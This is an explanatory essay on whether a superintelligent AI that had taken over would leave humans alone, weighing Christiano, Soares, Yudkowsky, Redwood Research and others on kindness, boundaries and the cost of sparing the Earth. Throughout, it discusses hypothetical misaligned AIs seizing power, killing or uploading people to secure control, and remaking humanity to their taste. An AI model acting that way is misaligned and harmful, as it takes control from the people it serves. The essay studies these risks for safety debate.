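# Leaving humans alone: non-interference and respect for boundaries as the cheapest kindness a superintelligent AI could show

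## What does it mean for a superintelligence to leave humans alone?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than all of humanity at nearly every task, including gaining and keeping power. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build one within the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. OpenAI is one of those companies, but on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. They wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026) points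 out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that labs respect it.

Humans could lose control of an AI because of its goals. Developers train an AI instead of writing its goals by hand, and training can leave it with goals that nobody chose. An AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended is *misaligned*. Money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, so a capable misaligned AI would have a reason to gather them. The philosopher Adam Bales sets out this argument in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. *Takeover* is the extreme case, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power without human consent. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* excludes from its definition power that AIs buy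 from humans in deals they mostly honour. Some experts call it implausible that even a single AI would slip beyond anyone's control, while others take the possibility seriously, according to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, an article about the International AI Safety Report.

How likely a takeover is and what would happen to people afterwards are separate questions. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that humans might suffer. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and company. *Domination* means that AIs hold illegitimate power over humans, whether or not they use it. A takeover would bring disenfranchisement almost by definition, and very probably domination. Incapacitation follows less directly. People might have no say in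 what becomes of the galaxy and still farm, marry and spend time with their neighbours, provided that the AIs in control let them.

### Kindness as a share of resources

People who argue about AI and human survival often imagine an AI that is either devoted to people or indifferent to them. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for taking the cases in between seriously. He suggested measuring an agent's *kindness* as the fraction of its resources it would use to help weaker agents get what they themselves want.

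This sense of kindness is narrower than the everyday one. It applies only to the weak agents that actually exist, not to more pleasing ones the strong agent could make in their place, and it depends on what the existing agents want. Christiano gives the example of someone who merely enjoys how cows look. Artificial cow-shaped objects might serve that person better, so their enjoyment isn't kindness to the cows.

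The fractions in question are very small. In the discussion beneath Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on many causes, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. A billionth is $100,000 a year, and a millionth is $100 million. Christiano puts the share humanity would spend on kindness above a millionth. A misaligned AI might spend a much smaller share that is still more than zero.

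Here, we count resources an AI forgoes for people's sake as resources it devotes to them. If an AI leaves a coal seam in the ground because people live above it, it gives up the coal even though it hands nothing over.

### Four attitudes to a town

Suppose a mining company plans an open pit beside a small town, and the ore extends under the houses. No court or police force can stop the company, so it is in roughly the same position as a superintelligence after a takeover. What happens to the town then depends on the company's attitude.

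If the company is *indifferent*, it will dig up the town even if it bears the town no malice. It wants ore, some of the ore lies under the school, and it places no value on the school.

A company that practises *non-interference* digs around the town. It does not kill the residents, take their land or drinking water, alter them, or coerce them. It also does not promise to help them. When the river floods or the children catch measles, the townspeople cope as they did before the company came.

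*Provision* means actively giving others resources, protection or services, such as a flood wall or a clinic. It matters who chooses what is given. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), describes niceness as giving some weight to other agents' preferences simply because they are theirs. (Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips.) A nice agent does not kill the others, and it also helps them "on their own terms" when this takes few resources, so the town gets a clinic if it wants one. This is different from granting every request. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an imaginary AI that grants any wish within a small budget of energy and matter, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity.

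The last attitude is *remaking*. The company is fond of the town and wants it to survive, but also wants to improve it. It pulls down the crooked streets, bans the noisy festival and sends the children to a school that teaches them to admire mining. This comes from what Carlsmith calls a *meddling preference*, a preference about what others do within the space that is properly theirs. The supplement describes an AI that preserves humanity after editing it to be more palatable, and compares this to what human conservationists might do to nature if they could, starting with the mosquitoes that kill children.

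These attitudes do not form a simple scale from less care to more. Remaking the town could cost the company much more than digging round it, and the residents might hate the result more than they would have hated the pit. Christiano's measure correctly excludes this spending, because it goes towards the town the company would prefer rather than what the townspeople want. Optimists and pessimists about AI agree more on this point than their forecasts suggest. Redwood Research thinks outright extinction is the less likely result of a takeover, yet it counts turning someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent as death. Soares, who is much more pessimistic, likewise refuses to count an "optimised" copy of humanity as humanity spared.

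### Why an indifferent AI would not leave people alone

Being indifferent to people is different from leaving them alone, though the two can sound alike in ordinary speech. A person who takes no interest in the neighbours usually leaves them in peace, but that person is restrained by laws and other people's disapproval, and has little use for the bricks in the neighbours' houses. In his essay, Soares asks what happens without those restraints.

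Soares argues that an indifferent AI would not leave humans alone just because the universe has plenty of resources elsewhere. A mining company can dig under a town as well as in the uninhabited hills, and if it is truly indifferent, it will dig wherever the ore is worth more than the cost of getting it out. Similarly, an AI could burn the energy in Earth's living things to get its other projects going sooner. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's much-repeated remark that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

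An AI could also harm humans without taking anything from the Earth. If it captured the Sun's whole output, everything on the planet would freeze. It might also see humans as a threat, since people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival. Soares expects an indifferent AI to find it easier to get rid of humans than to guard against that.

A mining company that is indifferent to a town can still spare it by luck, if the ore stops at the last house, but the residents are safe only until the company finds a use for the gravel under the town. Redwood Research considers a comparable case, in which an AI doesn't want rapid industrial growth, and thinks this makes little difference to the outcome. Other AIs with some power may want the growth, and even without it, people may die as a side effect of whatever else the AI is doing.

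An AI would therefore leave humans alone only if it had a preference for doing so that outweighed whatever it would gain by taking what they have. Soares makes a similar point about horses, whose numbers collapsed after cars arrived; those that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around. Soares and Christiano disagree about whether an AI would have such a preference towards humans. Christiano argues that the gains from killing humans are so small that even a very weak preference could be enough for the AI to spare them.

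Leaving people alone means more than keeping them alive. Redwood Research takes seriously the possibility that an AI with only a trace of concern for humans might boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. The people in the shelter would survive but lose nearly everything they had. Redwood Research thinks preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping human bodies alive, which would in turn take more than keeping people only as software. Non-interference therefore requires little compared with other kindnesses, but more than the least demanding way to prevent extinction, so an AI could care enough to keep people somewhere without caring enough to leave them where they are.

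### The claim in three parts

The hope that a superintelligence might leave humans alone, and that this would be worth something, rests on three claims:

1. Restraint is cheap. Sparing people and the things they live on would cost a superintelligence a tiny share of what it could otherwise use. (Redwood Research's guess, for the whole Earth, is probably less than a billionth.)
2. Slight care suffices. An AI whose kindness was about as small as that share would in fact hold back.
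3. Restraint secures something worth having. People whom the AI neither harmed nor helped would keep lives that they had reason to value.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Even a ten-dollar detour won't save anyone if the company places no value on the town, or if the town it slightly cares about is a tidier one with different people in it. Sparing the town can also become much more expensive when circumstances change. A month's delay is trivial for a company alone in the valley, but a company racing three rivals to the same deposit might lose all of it. For this reason, both Christiano and Redwood Research treat conflict or competition among AIs as a serious threat to people.

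People's views of the third claim depend on what they fear most about AI. Carlsmith separates the worry that AIs will kill everyone and take their things from the worry that AIs will steer the future towards something worthless, though the two usually go together. Non-interference addresses only the first. Carlsmith imagines a sect of law-abiding people who love paperclips and gradually become the dominant group by honest means. Everyone else keeps a secure and very ample backyard, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith would regard that as a catastrophic waste, but a very different sort of loss from murder and theft. The supplement also calls confining humanity to a "terrarium" a tragedy on a cosmic scale, and says a misaligned AI probably wouldn't provide even that. Someone who mainly wants their children to live to old age may value the terrarium more.

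### Where "alone" begins and ends

A mining company that has promised to leave a town alone still needs to know where its pit must stop, and whether the promise covers the cemetery outside the walls, the woods where people gather mushrooms, and the river ten miles upstream. Until it knows, the promise means very little, and the company could keep to the letter of it and still leave the town uninhabitable.

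A *boundary*, which some authors call a "membrane", separates a living system, such as a body, a home or a people, from its surroundings. Leaving humans alone then means not interfering with what lies within their boundaries. Some boundaries, such as skin or the wall of a house, are easy to identify. Others have long been disputed, and Carlsmith admits that any serious ethics of boundaries faces all the old puzzles about property, such as when a thing becomes somebody's and whether wild animals have a right to their territory. Some researchers have tried to define boundaries mathematically, which would at least make the question precise.

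Sunlight makes it hard to draw a boundary around humanity as a whole. If the boundary is the top of the atmosphere, an AI could take all the sunlight without crossing it, and everyone inside would freeze. If the boundary also includes the sunlight people need, the AI has to leave a gap in whatever it builds around the Sun.

Another difficulty is whether the boundary to respect is each person's or the group's. In one of the supplement's examples, an AI that cannot spare much matter for humans digitises their brains, puts them in a simulated world and then leaves them be. The first of them to master the workings of that world becomes its permanent dictator. The AI crossed every person's boundary when it digitised them. It then respects the boundary around the group, which leaves the other inhabitants at the dictator's mercy. Carlsmith notes that people who take borders seriously will often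 accept crossing one to stop a genocide on the other side. An AI that had promised only not to interfere would not have committed itself to intervening in such cases.

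## How much would it cost a superintelligence to spare the Earth?

The *opportunity cost* of a resource is what an agent gives up by not putting it to its best alternative use. An AI that spared the Earth would forgo some sunlight, the planet's matter and energy, and some time. The lost time is probably a much bigger loss than the sunlight, though debates often start with the sunlight.

### Sunlight

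A *Dyson shell* is a hypothetical structure around the Sun that captures nearly all its light. An AI that built one could keep the Earth lit by leaving a gap in it. To price the gap, imagine a sphere centred on the Sun and just large enough for the Earth to sit on its surface. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, which has an area of 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun to the Earth. The Earth intercepts only the light that falls on a disc of area πR², where R is the planet's radius. With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, the Earth's share of the light is:

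πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives nearly the same number and likens asking a superintelligence to spare that sunlight to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the Sun's output at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. These rounded figures give a similar share, 5 parts in ten billion.

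The calculation assumes that the gap follows the Earth around its orbit. A permanent slot along the whole orbit, as wide as the planet, would let out R/d of the Sun's light, where R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. That share is about 4 parts in 100,000, which is still small but more than 90,000 times what a moving gap would let out. The amount of sunlight the AI gives up therefore depends on how much engineering effort it makes.

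A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts. This is less than five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and about two parts in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) of the Sun's output. The true requirement is higher, because growing or manufacturing food also takes energy, but an AI that wanted only to keep human bodies alive could still do it with far less sunlight than the Earth receives.

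All this assumes an AI that wants all of the Sun's energy. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts would lose nothing by letting sunlight reach the Earth. Yudkowsky expects that at least one AI will want more. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would consider it a failure and build another.

Earth's sunlight would be a negligible share of the energy available to an AI that expected to leave the solar system. Ord estimates that a civilisation starting from here could affect about 20 billion galaxies, which together give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of light. The light that falls on the Earth is about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of that. The planet's matter is similarly negligible beside the 10²¹ or more stars in those galaxies. If such an AI loses anything noticeable by sparing the Earth, it must be something other than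 the planet's sunlight or matter.

### Delay

Sparing the Earth would constrain the AI at the start of its expansion, when the Earth is nearly all it has. Machines turn almost all the energy they use into heat. By Ord's figures, humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, and the Sun delivers roughly 17,000 times as much to the Earth. If an AI's industry stayed on the planet and doubled its energy use every month from humanity's level, after about fourteen months it would give off as much heat as the Earth gets from the Sun. People would have died of the heat well before then. To keep the planet habitable, the AI would have to cap its industry here while it built up capacity in space.

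The cap delays the AI by a fixed amount of time. If the delay is a month, the factories in space will stay a month behind where they would otherwise have been, even after they reach their full rate of growth.

In the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed in 2023 that the delay would be "more like a month than a year". He added that people who expect AI to become superintelligent very abruptly, as Soares and Yudkowsky do, should expect a delay of hours or days. Redwood Research reached a similar view in September 2025, saying the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Both are informed guesses made without a detailed model of how an AI economy would grow. Redwood Research describes its notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

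The next step, from a delay to a share of resources, rests on firmer ground. Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies are continually passing out of reach even of something travelling at the speed of light. Ord calculates that the region we can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and that the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the proportion lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Scaling that figure up and down gives the price of other delays:

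| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 0.008 |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| 5 years | 1 in 1 billion | 15 |
| 50 years | 1 in 100 million | 150 |

On Ord's figures, an AI would have to wait five years to lose a billionth of its long-run resources, so Redwood Research's estimate that the delay would lose it well under a billionth easily holds. Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, which corresponds to a delay of between five years and a little under two days. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) allowed for a delay of at most a year and put the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million, which is fifty times the loss that Ord's figures give for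 a year.

The result does not depend much on how fast the AI's spacecraft are. Slower craft reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that the proportion lost to delay is nearly the same at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, but a star like the Sun lasts for about ten billion years, so a year of waiting wastes only about another ten-billionth. The weakest assumption behind Ord's figures is that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord notes that there is some evidence against that model.

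Ord asked how much a patient human civilisation would lose by waiting, but his conclusion also applies to an AI. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster, or the whole venture safer, by one part in 5 billion. An ambitious AI might therefore delay its departure for years to improve its designs, and it could then lose almost nothing by keeping the Earth habitable in the meantime.

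### A small share of a very large total

The same loss is large in absolute terms. On Ord's figures, an average galaxy has at least 50 billion stars, so the quarter of a galaxy lost to a month's delay would contain more than ten billion. An AI with no interest in people would have no reason to give up that many stars for them.

The energy in living things, which Soares expects an indifferent AI to burn, can be valued the same way. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that the same area would collect from sunlight in a day, but warns that the calculation is years old. If burning all life on Earth let an AI leave ten days earlier, the AI would gain about a twelfth of a galaxy, or at least four billion stars.

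Christiano accepts that burning the biosphere would speed the AI up slightly, but considers the gain negligible compared with the delay from keeping the planet livable. Soares and Christiano could agree on all of these figures and still disagree about what the AI would do, because their dispute is over whether it would care about humans at all.

### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

The estimates so far are for keeping the Earth habitable for people. An AI that wanted only to keep people in existence could use fewer resources. Redwood Research guesses that keeping them only as *uploads*, minds that run as software after a brain scan, would take around a trillionth of long-run resources, possibly less. Its figure for an intact Earth is under a billionth, and keeping living people in shelters would fall somewhere between the two.

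The order follows from how much of the planet each option puts off limits. If people stay where they are, the air must remain breathable, the seas cool and the farmland in place, so the AI must limit its industry everywhere. If they live in shelters, it can let the oceans boil as long as it supplies air, food and cooling to a few sealed spaces. Uploads need no habitat, and the AI could store the scans during the hurried early months and run them later, when energy was plentiful.

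The timing of the cost matters as much as its size. In the discussion beneath Matolcsi's post, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes, argued that most of the expected cost comes early, from keeping humans alive and happy before the AI is really smart. Buck Shlegeris agreed, but pointed out that the AI doesn't have to give up Earth's sunlight, the cost people often cite, until late. Greenblatt noted that the early cost would presumably be much lower if the AI physically killed everyone and scanned their brains. People plainly don't want this, and Redwood Research counts a forced upload as a death unless the person would be fine with it on reflection.

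Leaving people where they are therefore makes the AI give up more resources than any of these other ways of keeping them in existence. Delaying its expansion by a month at the start loses it more than ten billion stars. It would lose far fewer by scanning everyone, expanding at full speed and later giving humanity a thousand stars.

So non-interference takes the fewest resources only among kindnesses that let people keep the lives they already have. On Redwood Research's rough figures, an AI that spent a hundredth of a billionth of its resources on kindness could easily store everybody, but that share would be enough to leave them on the Earth only if doing so delayed the AI by less than about three weeks.

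### When the price goes up

These estimates apply to an AI that has already taken control, has no rivals and is in no hurry. If any of those conditions changes, sparing the Earth can require a sacrifice thousands or millions of times larger.

An AI might be in a hurry because it values resources less the later it gets them, as people do when they prefer money now to money next year. If it discounted the future by just 1% a year, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of everything it hoped for, which is about 50 million times what it would lose in galaxies. Redwood Research lists impatience among the reasons why very slight care might fail to save people, and gives the example of an AI that loses much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount rate of about 0.0012% a year, which would be extraordinarily patient by human standards, is enough to reach one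 part in a million.

Redwood Research finds some comfort in impatience, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans. That seems right for an AI that wants its rewards this year, but mild impatience is much less reassuring. An AI that discounted the future by 0.0012% a year would still care a good deal about what it owned ten thousand years from now, so it would have nearly as much reason to seize power as a perfectly patient one.

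An AI could also want the Earth in particular. Christiano mentions one set on turning this planet into a giant datacentre. The abundance of other planets does not reduce what such an AI would give up by sparing the Earth, because no other planet will do.

An AI also has more to lose from delay if it has rivals. If every AI starts expanding a few days late, they lose very little in total, but a single AI that starts late can lose a large part of its share to the others. Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month, and one gives up a month of growth to keep the Earth habitable, leaving it half the size of its rival. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their size, it will get a third instead of a half. It loses a sixth of the universe, whereas an AI without rivals would have lost one part in 60 billion from the same delay.

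The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing to wait, since neither would then fall behind. Redwood Research therefore treats a race as dangerous only if the AIs cannot coordinate and sparing humans would take a substantial fraction of each one's resources. In 2023, Christiano thought conflict among powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares replied that a long fight over resources was unlikely because a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. An AI would therefore give up less by sparing the Earth in Soares's scenario than in Christiano's, although Soares is much more pessimistic about whether it would care enough to do so.

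An AI may have the most to lose from sparing the Earth while it is still fighting for control, because it could lose its chance of getting anything. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the discussion under Matolcsi's post, conceded that an AI sure of victory might not lose much by sparing humanity, though he still thought it would be too much for the AI to give up. Before then, he argued, each year that the AI held back from remaking the Earth would be another year in which someone could build a hostile AI or an asteroid could strike. Even a slight risk of this kind would far outweigh the losses estimated earlier. If an extra month raised the AI's chance of losing everything by one in a million, the expected loss would be 60,000 times as large as the loss of the galaxies it would miss.

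Killing people could also help an AI take over. Christiano suggests that a weak AI might carry out threats to make humans back down, or might have no way short of killing them to be sure they weren't a danger. Redwood Research likewise expects a larger share of people to die if the AIs that take over are less powerful. Failed attempts could kill many people too, and if there are many rogue AIs, it is more likely that one would gain from something like a pandemic. But an AI may need human allies for a while, and mass killing would drive them away. Matolcsi agrees that a takeover could be very violent while the AI secured its position, but doesn't see why hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step. Once secure, the AI would still have to watch people closely enough to stop them building a rival, which Christiano thinks would take a tiny share of an advanced civilisation's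 resources.

Sparing the Earth could also require little sacrifice at first but more later. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raemon (2025) generously assumes that the early AIs are fairly nice, that defences against runaway AIs work, and that the AIs agree to treat the Earth as a protected zone. Raemon still expects most biological humans to die, or to die out, 10 to 80 years later, and regards the upper end of that range as very unrealistic. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, at least some of them will want to take all they can, and those that take more leave more descendants. While the solar system has plenty of unused matter, they give up little by leaving the Earth alone. Once they have turned the rest into computers and sent probes to claim the stars beyond, the Earth is one of the few things nearby left to take.

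Raemon illustrates the pressure with *Factorio*, a video game in which the player builds factories on a planet with hostile native creatures. Raemon was determined not to harm them, but the only known oil lay under one of their colonies, so Raemon spent a long time looking for another field. Later, some of the creatures kept attacking a mine near their camp, and Raemon was very tempted to wipe the camp out. A game is weak evidence about superintelligences, so Raemon turns to the history of empires for real cases. The argument also assumes that no single AI or alliance is in charge, since a lasting authority that cared about the Earth could keep enforcing the agreement. Raemon thinks the AIs could set up such an authority, but only while those that still cared were strong enough to impose it. Waiting even a year might be too long, because a year could span many generations of minds that run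 so much faster than ours.

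## Would an AI that cared only slightly choose to leave humans alone?

For a secure and patient superintelligence, sparing the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of its long-run resources. Whether it would give up that much depends on what it wants, and needing so little doesn't create the desire to do it. Yudkowsky illustrates this by comparing the Earth's sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who still won't send a stranger the $77. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, but his desire for it, rather than his wealth, would explain nearly all of the purchase. Even if he bought $77 items at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, which is far fewer than the number of possible things to spend it on.

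Yudkowsky was answering people who say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone, whatever their goals, because the solar system is so big. He also rejects the hope that humans could keep their sunlight by trading with an AI. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything with less labour, but it assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land that party lives on, and an AI could probably do more with the Earth's sunlight than humans could do for the AI with the same light.

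Readers raised several objections in the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (2024), the same essay under another title. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) One noted that Arnault has given away roughly $100 million, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another replied that he gives for his own purposes, which don't include helping you. A third thought the real obstacle was the number of people who could ask, since $77 for everybody alive would come to over $600 billion, whereas there is only one Earth to spare. Someone answered that humanity would also be one claimant among many, perhaps behind several generations of more accomplished AIs. Someone else pointed out that humans already exist, so the AI has to do something about them, which isn't true of every good cause it might support.

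The most important objection for non-interference is that humans are asking to keep what they already have, not to receive a gift. The reader who raised it offered a different analogy. You founded a company that made $77 a year, Arnault seized it in a hostile takeover and built it up until it made $170 billion a year, and now you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. The reader expects that the real Arnault would agree, but concedes that a superintelligence might not.

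The pension is a much more sympathetic request than the gift, but only to someone who already thinks that taking is worse than not giving. An AI that wanted only resources would gain the same amount by refusing either request. So Yudkowsky is right about an AI that doesn't care at all, and the open question is how likely an AI is to care a little.

### Where a trace of kindness could come from

Christiano made the case for slight care in a long exchange with Soares in 2023. He started from humans, the only highly intelligent minds we have been able to observe. Human preferences vary between people and within each person, and some of them are kind to creatures too weak to help in return. He read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth, a million times less than his low estimate for humans, and he asked what makes humans so unusual. Nobody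 designed people to be kind, and because acting on such a weak preference takes almost no resources, neither evolution nor training would do much to remove it.

A mind with many preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose an AI has a thousand equally strong preferences, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

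That single preference would then direct a thousandth of the AI's resources, far more than the AI would need to spare the Earth. But Christiano himself says that the chances multiply only to the extent that the preferences are uncorrelated, and if the same training produced all thousand preferences, they might all lack kindness.

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a particular history in which our ancestors traded favours, couldn't keep exact track of who was related to whom, and used their own feelings to understand other people's. As Christiano summarises him, he gives aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs trained by present methods about zero. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same causes. If ten separate causes each made humans a bit kinder, other minds probably have their own causes of kindness, and with so many causes the total should vary less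 between kinds of mind. Obvious candidates for AIs are that developers train them on the writing of people who are often kind and then reward them for seeming kind.

One counterargument did impress Christiano. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they were very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and that training might gradually remove its kindness. He thinks this would happen only if kindness were a handicap in training.

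Soares and Yudkowsky put much less weight on the niceness that training produces. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice, because it may have quite different reasons for acting that way. In a 2023 interview, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agreed that a tiny amount of care would be enough to save people, but he thinks it is as hard to produce as complete care. He compared this to wanting a computer that usually runs DOS and very occasionally runs Windows 11, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

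That comparison works if people have to put the care into the AI on purpose, but Christiano suggests that it might arise by accident, as it did in humans. We can't tell from a single example how often such accidents happen. He accepts that the chance could be 50% or somewhat lower, but he rejects a figure near zero.

A reader of Redwood Research's notes argued that a takeover is evidence about how much the AI cares, because developers who had made an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. The reader therefore thought that if an AI had taken over, there was only about a 1% chance that training had made it care in a way that spares people. The inference is reasonable, but 1% seems too low. An AI could care a billion times more about its other goals than about people, seize power for those goals, and still care enough about people for it to matter.

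### Kind in the wrong way

Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doubts that people would enjoy the result. He calls the quality Christiano describes *pseudokindness*, because "kindness" has too many connotations, and he thinks it is badly underdefined. An AI that wants weak agents to get what they want has to decide which things count as agents, and whether their wants are the ones they state, the ones their behaviour reveals, or the ones they would have after long reflection. It also has to decide whether to let a baby grow up. The AI would be clever enough to find our answers, but it might have no interest in using them. Soares guesses that most of the possible answers end with people dead, and that others end with people ruined by getting what they wished for.

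Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could raise the fish into beings who understood friendship. Someone may refuse to spend even a millionth of their resources on what you want if the same money could buy a similar outcome they like better. Soares guesses that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of granting its wishes or leaving it to mature.

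Christiano thought this misdescribed ordinary people. If we tried to help some creatures and they hated our way of helping, most of us would try another way. He allowed that some utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they produce, might "help" in a way the creatures found as bad as murder, but he considered that peculiar to utilitarians. Soares replied that the creatures might approve every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Christiano thought that standard was too high, since he was asking only whether the help would turn out as bad as death. In practice, he argued, people who respect others' preferences usually respect their independence too, without first working out what those others would want after ideal reflection.

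The exchange led Soares to take somewhat more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them, and he thought Christiano's argument could support a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. He remained much more sceptical that an AI would treat people the way they would hope.

### An unsure helper can do nothing

Another participant asked Soares whether one could, at worst, leave the aliens alone. Someone who is afraid of ruining them by giving them power before they are wise can decide not to give them power.

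This is a strong reply, because most of Soares's examples are of help that goes wrong. Granting wishes or teaching friendship requires an AI to do something to people. An AI that leaves them alone doesn't have to answer most of his hard questions. For example, it doesn't need a theory of what babies want if it lets parents raise them. The participant added that an agent who cares about what aliens want can also care about how they would choose to change their minds, which is also something they want. Restraint protects this too, because aliens who are left alone can keep changing their minds in their own way.

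But doubt about how to help leads to restraint only if the AI is willing to give something up. A doctor who is unsure about a medicine loses nothing by leaving it in the bottle. An expanding AI that wants to leave people alone has to hold back its industry on Earth, so it must care enough to accept the delay. It must also be in doubt, and a superintelligence might know precisely what people want and prefer something else, just as a person can wish fish understood friendship without being unsure what fish are like.

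Soares's main answer is that those who care about weaker beings usually want to improve them. In the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that humans who decided to preserve the environment might well change it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI might treat humanity the same way. In the supplement, he and Yudkowsky give the example of insect larvae that chew tunnels through living flesh. A mature humanity with enough power might insist that the larvae at least use an anaesthetic, if it let them exist at all. An agent that wants to preserve something also has many other wishes, and some of them may be about what that thing should be like.

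Habryka expects an AI's idea of kindness to change as the AI reflects on it. The AI might decide that it is arbitrary to favour the people who happen to be alive now over all the beings it could create, or it might direct its kindness at an idealised human that no living person resembles. Habryka thinks it more likely than not that his own views would change in a similar way. Christiano answered that treating actual and possible creatures impartially is typical of utilitarians but very rare among other people. He doesn't believe humans would lose 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures if they had long enough to think.

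The larvae are a weaker precedent for humans than Soares suggests, because people can object and larvae can't. But many missionaries and colonial administrators heard objections from the people they were trying to improve and carried on. Another contributor to the debate argued that humans have learned to care for each other well partly because, over many generations, recipients pushed back against bad care. People living under a superintelligence would have little power to push back, and would have to hope that its care already included respecting their refusals.

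The fact that leaving humans alone would take few resources doesn't settle whether an AI that cared only slightly would do it. If the AI has one faint preference for leaving people as they are and another for changing them to suit its taste, it has enough resources to act on either, and will probably act on the stronger one.

### Caring a little and caring enough

Even an AI that cared about people in the right way might not care enough. One reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* imagined an AI willing to pay a dollar for your survival. A dollar would not be enough in an economy that was rapidly taking the Earth apart, because breathable air and food would be complicated manufactured goods that cost more. The same reader observed that an AI might prefer a world with one more happy human, other things being equal, but never act on that preference because other things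 are not equal.

A critic of Redwood Research's notes illustrated the problem with fruit. Suppose you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and the two cost the same. Unless you especially like variety, you will spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1% of it toward apples. In the same way, an AI that values humanity at 1% of what it would lose by sparing humanity will take the resources rather than spare 1% of humanity.

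Two simple formulas show what is at stake. Let G be the number of galaxies the AI eventually gets, let H be 1 if it leaves humans alone and 0 if it doesn't, and let c measure how much it cares. One possible AI tries to maximise:

G + cH

It will leave humans alone only if c is larger than the number of galaxies it would lose. If sparing them means a month's delay, this AI must value leaving humans alone more highly than ten billion stars. If it values humanity as highly as a thousand stars, which sounds generous, people die. Another possible AI gets less and less satisfaction from each extra galaxy, and tries to maximise:

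log G + cH

Losing a small fraction f of its galaxies lowers the AI's log G by about f, so the AI will leave humans alone whenever c is larger than f. For a month's delay, f is about 1 in 60 billion, so very little care is enough, and the total number of galaxies no longer matters.

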